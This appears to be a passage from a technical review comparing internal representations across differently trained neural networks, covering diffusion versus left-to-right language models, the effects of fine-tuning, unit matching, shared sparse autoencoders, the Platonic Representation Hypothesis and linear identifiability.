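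A fairer comparison would need matched models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two small models with the same dimensions, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, one left to right and the other by masked diffusion. The left-to-right model learned faster but overfitted earlier. Among 1,000 generated samples, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3% for the left-to-right model. The study focuses on training and output, but researchers could use its published weights to measure similarity, skip layers and fit linear probes in two networks that differ mainly in their objective.

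### When concepts form during text diffusion

In a diffusion model, concepts can also form earlier or later in the denoising process. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA, Dream and two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, and tracked features for topic, sentiment and style as the models generated text. In MDLM's deepest layer, topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the process, while sentiment features took 23%. Image diffusion models likewise form the layout before the style.

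The large models developed features at different points in the process. In LLaDA's deepest layer, sentiment features grew mostly in the first eighth, while topic and style features formed more gradually. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter at every layer examined. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this timing from its initial left-to-right training. Dream differs from LLaDA in the timing of named concepts as well as in cosine similarity, though the difference in training data could contribute here too.

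The amount of masking also affects what researchers can read from a single pass. In a small test on LLaDA, *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could identify the type of a hidden word much more easily when few words were masked than when most were. As with noisy photographs, some of this difference must come from how much of the input remains visible.

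Zhou and colleagues also compared features across the four models and concluded that the training objective shapes them more than architecture does. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and data but use different diffusion losses, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. MDLM's features were closer to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are about 60 times larger but use the same family of loss as MDLM. All of these similarities are low. SEDD is also the only model with the other loss, so anything else unusual about it could explain the difference. Autoencoders can learn different features from the same activations, so the comparison needs a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model.

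Wang and colleagues found that replacing the activations in one of Dream's early layers with a sparse autoencoder's approximation could lower the model's prediction loss. The effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen2.5, so the diffusion training that followed Dream's left-to-right training altered how its early layers work, even though their similarity profile hardly changed.

### Reusing left-to-right representations for diffusion

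*Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping a left-to-right model's internal organisation helps or hinders a diffusion model made from it. The researchers copied Qwen3, a left-to-right model, changed only the attention mask, from causal to bidirectional, and trained the copy to restore masked words. To preserve the original organisation, a second loss pulled the copy's vectors at every layer towards those that a frozen Qwen3 produced from the same text without masks. The method resembles REPA, except that the target vectors come from the original model instead of an outside encoder.

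The researchers compared this with the same diffusion training without the second loss, running both for 200,000 steps. They measured the share of programming problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts. Alignment raised it from 24.9% to 31.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% for one with 1.7 billion. It also remained effective with about a sixtieth of the text. Freezing the word embeddings and feed-forward layers made training up to twice as fast without lowering quality, so most parts of the network did not need to change for the conversion.

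Peng and colleagues' results support the claim that representations learned left to right are good enough for diffusion. This is narrower than their inference that representations of language are universal regardless of the order in which a model generates words. Because the second loss forced the two networks to be similar, their similarity doesn't show what diffusion training would produce from scratch. The gains may also have come partly from the richer training signal. The original sees the whole text up to each position, so the copy has to predict a full vector for missing content as well as the missing word.

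LLaDA and the aligned Qwen3 models can both generate text by diffusion, but only LLaDA developed its representations through diffusion training alone. The objective evidently does not determine a single internal organisation. In the encoder experiments, a period of next-token prediction also changed the early layers in ways that later masked training did not undo.

### After pretraining

Leading chat models are a harder case because next-token prediction is only their first stage of training. Developers then train them on example conversations, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Preference training is partly discriminative, since the reward often comes from a network that has learned to tell better answers from worse ones. Any of these stages could therefore have shaped a concept in the finished model.

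The available evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. Wang and colleagues inserted sparse autoencoders trained on Dream's base version into its instruction-tuned version. At five of the six layers, they worked almost as well as autoencoders trained on the tuned version, but at the deepest layer the base version's autoencoder raised the prediction loss much more, particularly when the model was answering instructions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* likewise reports that fine-tuning strengthened existing features and the connections between them, which improved output in languages other than English.

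If an autoencoder still fits, the old directions remain, but the network may use them differently. Dream's base and chat versions share their diffusion training, yet with four layers skipped, one kept 68% of its GSM8K score and the other kept 18%. If instruction tuning caused this difference, then a late stage of training can alter how a network depends on its layers by about as much as some differences that researchers attribute to the training objective.

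Fine-tuning for reasoning may have broader effects. Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which had further training on mathematics and written-out reasoning. Tokens in the mathematical version were more spread out, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model keeps more of the context. The extra mathematical text could have caused this without the reasoning examples.

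Evidence from a production model also suggests that post-training reuses concepts from pretraining. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotions such as fear and desperation, and that these influence what it writes. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the researchers' account, the representations come from pretraining, where emotional context helps to predict human writing, and post-training adapts them to the role of an assistant.

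Existing research covers preference training and reinforcement learning less well than fine-tuning on examples. Goel and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can reshape the geometry of representations in left-to-right models, but leave open whether it would make diffusion models more or less similar to left-to-right ones. All the chat models in the steering studies had some post-training, so the best depths for steering them may differ from those for a purely pretrained network.

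### Contrastive fine-tuning of a language model

Developers can also turn a left-to-right model into an embedding model for search by training it contrastively. LLM2Vec, a well-known method, removes the causal mask, briefly trains the model to fill in masked words and then applies contrastive training. Skean and colleagues compared two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 with the original. In both, small changes to a text, such as swapped characters, altered the embedding less than in the original, as one would expect from training that rewards similar embeddings for matching texts. However, the spread of tokens within a text rose in the version trained without labels and fell in the version with an additional supervised stage.

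Contrastive training also does not always make the last layer the best. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tested the layers of an LLM2Vec model trained without labels and found an intermediate layer that beat the last by at least 2% on average, as in Pythia and Mamba. In MAE, however, brief contrastive training made accuracy climb steeply over the late blocks. LLM2Vec changes the attention mask and adds masked prediction before the contrastive stage, so its results cannot isolate the effect of contrastive training. Comparing each layer's features just before and just after the contrastive stage would show whether that stage creates new concepts or only makes existing ones easier to use for search.

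## Whether differently trained models share concepts

Networks that generate images and networks that label them both learn from pictures of the same world, so they might form many of the same concepts despite their different objectives. Researchers have found matching units in classifiers, contrastive encoders and image generators, and according to one prominent hypothesis, capable networks will converge on a single representation of the world. Other studies find that the training objective strongly affects which inputs a network represents as similar. These results conflict less than they seem to, because two networks can represent the same concept in different layers and at different strengths.

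### Matching units without labels

Network dissection names a unit by comparing it with objects people have outlined. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) instead compares units across networks, so it can also find shared concepts that nobody has named. The researchers used three kinds of GAN and five networks that take images as input: a classifier, CLIP, two versions of DINO, and MAE. The paper counts all five as discriminative, although MAE's training was generative.

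The matching has five steps.

1. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and the researchers record the map of every unit for each image.
2. They run the other networks on the same images and record the maps of units in all layers.
3. For each pair of units, they enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger and correlate the two over all positions in all images.
4. They keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
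5. They keep the GAN units that have a partner in every other network, and group those that respond alike into one concept.

About 50 concepts typically remained. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

The paper does not report what share of each network these units make up, but it must be small. MAE's encoder has 36,864 such units, with 3,072 in each of its 12 blocks. Even if each concept took up five units, 50 concepts would account for only 0.7% of them. The total across all kinds of pictures could be larger, because each set of concepts covers only one kind, such as a single breed of dog. Any two of the networks probably also share more, because requiring a partner in every network is strict.

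Matched units can help reconstruct and edit images. When the researchers searched for a code that would make a GAN reproduce a real photograph, also optimizing the code so that the GAN's units matched their partners in CLIP reduced the perceptual distance (LPIPS) from 0.48 to 0.44. They also emptied a glass of beer and cleared food from a plate in images by lowering the map of one or two matched units and searching for a code that fitted the new map.

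Correlation can also mislead. In one picture, matched units in a GAN and in DINO both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible. Because the GAN supplies all the images, the method cannot find a concept that the GAN cannot generate.

### More shared units, but a smaller share

The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, perhaps because the noisy input at each step determines the result more than any single unit does. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used diffusion transformers that produce an image in one step. They matched units in these models with units in CLIP-style encoders, DINOv2 and Pixio, at sizes of up to about 5 billion parameters, and counted a pair only if each unit was the other's best match.

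The number of shared units followed a power law:

$$N_{\text{shared}} = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $N$ is the average number of units in the two networks. With ten times as many units, two networks therefore share about three to five times as many, and the shared proportion falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the procedure alone does not produce it. Left-to-right language models followed a power law with exponents in the same range.

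Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by suggesting that features compete for units. The most useful features each get their own unit, and independently trained networks tend to have the same ones. Each network mixes the many less useful features across units in its own way. Consistent with this, shared units became more selective as networks grew, while the other units remained less selective. Two networks could still share a mixed feature as a direction that combines many units, but this method would miss it.

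### One dictionary for three networks

Sparse autoencoders can find such directions. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the last layers of three image transformers: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned from captions; and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, but all three use the same list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the encoder of a randomly chosen network $i$ turns that network's activations into features, and every decoder tries to rebuild its own network's activations from them:

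$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert h_j - D_j(E_i(h_i)) \rVert$$

The loss is lowest when a feature has the same meaning in all three networks. For example, if the "dog face" feature is active for SigLIP, DINOv2's decoder should be able to use it.

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in each network. A feature could still have been active on different images in each one, so the researchers also measured how often all three networks activated it on the same patch. For the 100 or so most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time.

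| Network | Average share of a feature's activations that coincide in all three | Shared features that resemble one from the network's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 26.6% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34.4% | 23% |
| Classifier | 32.6% | 38% |

The last column is a useful check because the joint loss favors shared features, while the loss for a network's own autoencoder does not. Between a quarter and two fifths of the shared features also appeared in the network's own autoencoder by a fairly loose standard (a cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with none for random directions. The rest may be concepts that ordinary autoencoders miss, or they may be products of the joint training. The overlap between two ordinary autoencoders trained on one network would be a better baseline.

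Thasarathan and colleagues found that features active in all three networks at once tended to be the most important (a correlation of 0.63). Some of this correlation is automatic, because they measured importance partly by average activation, and a feature that is active often has a higher average and more chances to be active in all three networks at once.

Some features belonged almost entirely to one network. Only DINOv2 had features for converging perspective lines, tilted views and depth, which the researchers attribute to its training on different views and masked patches. None of the three networks is an image generator, so the study measures overlap only among networks trained largely by discriminative methods.

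### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the boldest claim for shared concepts. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and texts are shadows of the same world, so networks that model either of them well enough should represent that world.

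"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect differently trained models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if one exists, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in both networks and count how many appear on both lists:

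$$m = \frac{1}{k}\,\lvert S_f(x) \cap S_g(x) \rvert$$

The score is the average of $m$ over all inputs, with $k = 10$. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks.

Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more of 19 classification tasks had internal representations more similar to one another. Sixty were convolutional networks trained contrastively on various image collections, many of them synthetic. The result therefore mainly concerns data and competence and provides little evidence about the choice of objective.

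A second comparison covers models that differ much more. Vision networks were given 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and language models trained by next-token prediction were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the vision networks' nearest neighbours among the images. The vision networks included classifiers, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. CLIP agreed most with the language models, as expected given that it was trained on captions.

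The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours matched on average. Random lists would score about 0.01 (10 divided by 1,023), so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap comes from details missing from short captions.

They also derive convergence for an idealised contrastive learner. As with InfoNCE, the similarity it learns for two observations $a$ and $b$ reflects how much more often they occur together than by chance:

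$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. But the argument fails when an observation leaves out information about the event, as a caption or a randomly recoloured photograph does. It also covers only contrastive learners, so it does not show that a diffusion model would reach the same similarities.

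### Objections to the hypothesis

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour score. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, and a clearer one as they considered fewer neighbours. Capable networks therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs they place very close together than in how they arrange everything else. Huh and colleagues defend the nearest-neighbour score by arguing that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

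Some of the apparent alignment may come from a growing number of possible chance correlations, according to Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). The choice of layers could contribute to this, for example. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision network and kept the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high one. Random neighbour lists could hardly reach 0.16 this way, so the objection seems to cast more doubt on how fast agreement grows with scale than on whether there is any.

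*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the Platonic explanation that their representations converge on the probability distribution over events in the world. It argues that this distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose that units in two networks respond to horses and also, at dusk, to cows. The units might represent "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or they might represent "horse or cow at dusk". A correlation between the units doesn't show which of these they represent, since both networks could be making the same mistake.

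The claim that models converge also depends on which differences between them are ignored. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". If only rotations are allowed, convergence is a strong claim, because the distances between representations must match. If any reversible transform is allowed, two networks that keep the same information are equivalent, however differently they arrange it.

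### Agreement across datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) tests whether networks that are alike on one collection of images are also alike on others. Ciernik and colleagues calculated CKA between all pairs of 64 vision networks, separately for 23 datasets that ranged from flowers to medical scans. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two lists of CKA scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs of networks most alike on flowers are also the most alike on scans. The average correlation was 0.756, so relative similarity largely carries over between datasets.

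How well it carried over depended mainly on the training objective. It was most consistent for the 20 self-supervised networks, which learned from images without labels or captions, and least consistent between the 14 networks trained on captions and the 30 trained on labels. Architecture made little difference, and size made less difference than the objective. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the analysis centered on six networks that combined the three kinds of training with two architectures.

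Training data remains a possible confound. Only the networks trained on captions used the largest datasets, and all the networks trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet used labels. In a separate test, four convolutional designs gave more consistent similarities when trained on Places365 than when trained on ImageNet, so the content of the training images matters too.

Consistency also differs from similarity. The self-supervised networks were the most consistent, but the networks trained on captions resembled one another most on individual datasets. The study's three categories do not separate generative from discriminative training, since only three of the 20 self-supervised networks, all versions of MAE, learned by reconstructing images.

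The results limit the Platonic hypothesis. Accurate networks tended to have similar representations on narrow collections such as flowers or pets, but many pairs of accurate networks did not on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied photographs contain many cues, such as backgrounds, so networks can succeed in different ways.

### Choosing the odd one out

Networks can also be tested against human judgements of similarity. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared networks' choices with 1.46 million answers from people who saw three objects and chose the odd one out. A network's choice is the image left over after the two with the most similar representations are paired. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, even the best possible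 predictor would match only 67.2% of their choices.

ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives differed substantially in how often they matched people. Different architectures trained with the same objective matched people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracy varied. Across all networks, ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted the match with people (a correlation of 0.10). Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, but more varied training data improved the match.

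The objectives in this study were all discriminative, but even small differences between them affected how well the models matched people. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which push apart representations of different images, matched people better than three methods that only bring together views of the same image, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a linear transformation of each network's representation to predict people's choices, and tested it on objects not used in training. The networks matched people's choices better, with the best reaching 60% to 61.5%, and the differences between objectives shrank. The same transformations also improved agreement with people in two other experiments, so the gains were not specific to one task. The networks evidently already contained many of the concepts that people rely on, but the original distances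 gave those concepts too little weight.

### When two models must agree

A theorem describes one situation in which two networks have to agree up to a linear transformation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that choose a target $y$ for an input $x$ from a set of candidates:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

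Here $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the candidate. Suppose a second network, with $f^*$ and $g^*$, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two candidates $a$ and $b$, the ratio $p(a \mid x)/p(b \mid x)$ is then the same in both networks. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(g(a) - g(b)) \cdot f(x) = (g^*(a) - g^*(b)) \cdot f^*(x)$$

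Now choose $M$ such pairs of candidates. Let the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ be the columns of a matrix $L$, and the corresponding differences in the second network the columns of $L^*$. The $M$ equations become

$$L^\top f(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x)$$

If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

$$f^*(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L\,L^{*-1})^\top$$

The matrix $A$ doesn't depend on $x$, so one linear transformation converts the first network's representation of every input into the second's.

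The result is easy to check with one dimension and two labels. If the first network has $g(a) - g(b) = 3$ and the second has $g^*(a) - g^*(b) = 2$, equal probabilities require $3f(x) = 2f^*(x)$. The second representation is therefore 1.5 times the first for every input.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. A classifier needs at least $M + 1$ classes to meet it, where $M is the dimension of the representation. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are enough for a transformer with a 768-dimensional representation but not for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions. Two ResNet-50s could give identical probabilities even if their representations differed in directions orthogonal to the class weights.

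The formula covers several kinds of training.

| Training | Input $x$ | Target $y$ | Vector $g(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An image | Its label | Output weights for the label |
| Contrastive training | One view or patch | The matching view or patch | The encoded candidate |
| Next-token prediction | The preceding tokens | The next token | Output weights for the token |
| Masked prediction of words | The visible words | A hidden word | Output weights for the word |

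Roeder and colleagues call this family of models discriminative, including GPT-2, because each model predicts by choosing among candidates. Image diffusion models don't belong to it because they estimate noise instead.

However, the theorem compares two networks that perform the same prediction task. A classifier assigns probabilities to labels, and a next-pixel network assigns them to colours. They have no common $y$ whose probabilities could be equal, so the first step of the proof fails. It also fails for a next-token model and a masked model, because they see different parts of the text. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out shared concepts in such pairs.

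The guarantee also assumes exactly equal probabilities, which real networks only approach. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, contrastive networks trained on small photographs became more alike, up to a linear transformation, with more data and wider layers. The guarantee applies only to the last representation before the output, so it doesn't cover the middle layers, where concepts are often easiest to read in generative networks. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier ones.

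Two networks can learn similar representations without capturing the true factors behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses that Roeder and colleagues relate learned representations only to each other, not to those factors. It suggests that a theory connecting learned representations to the true factors might explain the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe.

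### The same concepts at different strengths

Two representations can look quite different even when they are related by a linear transformation. Suppose one network represents object and colour as two independent numbers with equal variance, and a second network represents the same numbers but scales colour down to a tenth of its size. Without noise, a linear probe can recover both concepts perfectly from either network. But the CKA between the networks is only 0.71, and an image's nearest neighbours in the second network depend almost entirely on the object. Whether the networks share the concept of colour therefore depends on whether we compare them using linear probes or nearest neighbours.

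A shared dictionary can give the same feature a different strength in each network, whereas CKA and odd-one-out choices depend directly on strength. This could explain why Thasarathan and colleagues found many common features while other researchers found large effects of the objective. The improvement Muttenthaler and colleagues got by re-weighting representations supports this explanation, though only for discriminative networks. REPA translates between a diffusion model's representations and an encoder's, so its success likewise requires compatible information but not identical representations.

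Two models can also represent the same concept at different depths. *Rosetta Neurons* searches all layers for each unit's partner, and Huh and colleagues keep the best pair of layers. Either method would match a concept in the middle of a generator with the same concept near the end of a classifier, so such matches are compatible with the different depth profiles that linear probes find in Image GPT and in classifiers.

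Networks can also share a core of concepts and differ in the rest. DINOv2, for example, has perspective features as well as hundreds of features that it shares with SigLIP and the classifier. Unit matches between diffusion transformers and encoders could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could record each matched unit's layer and how much of that layer's variance the unit explains, then compare the depth and strength of concepts known to be in both networks.
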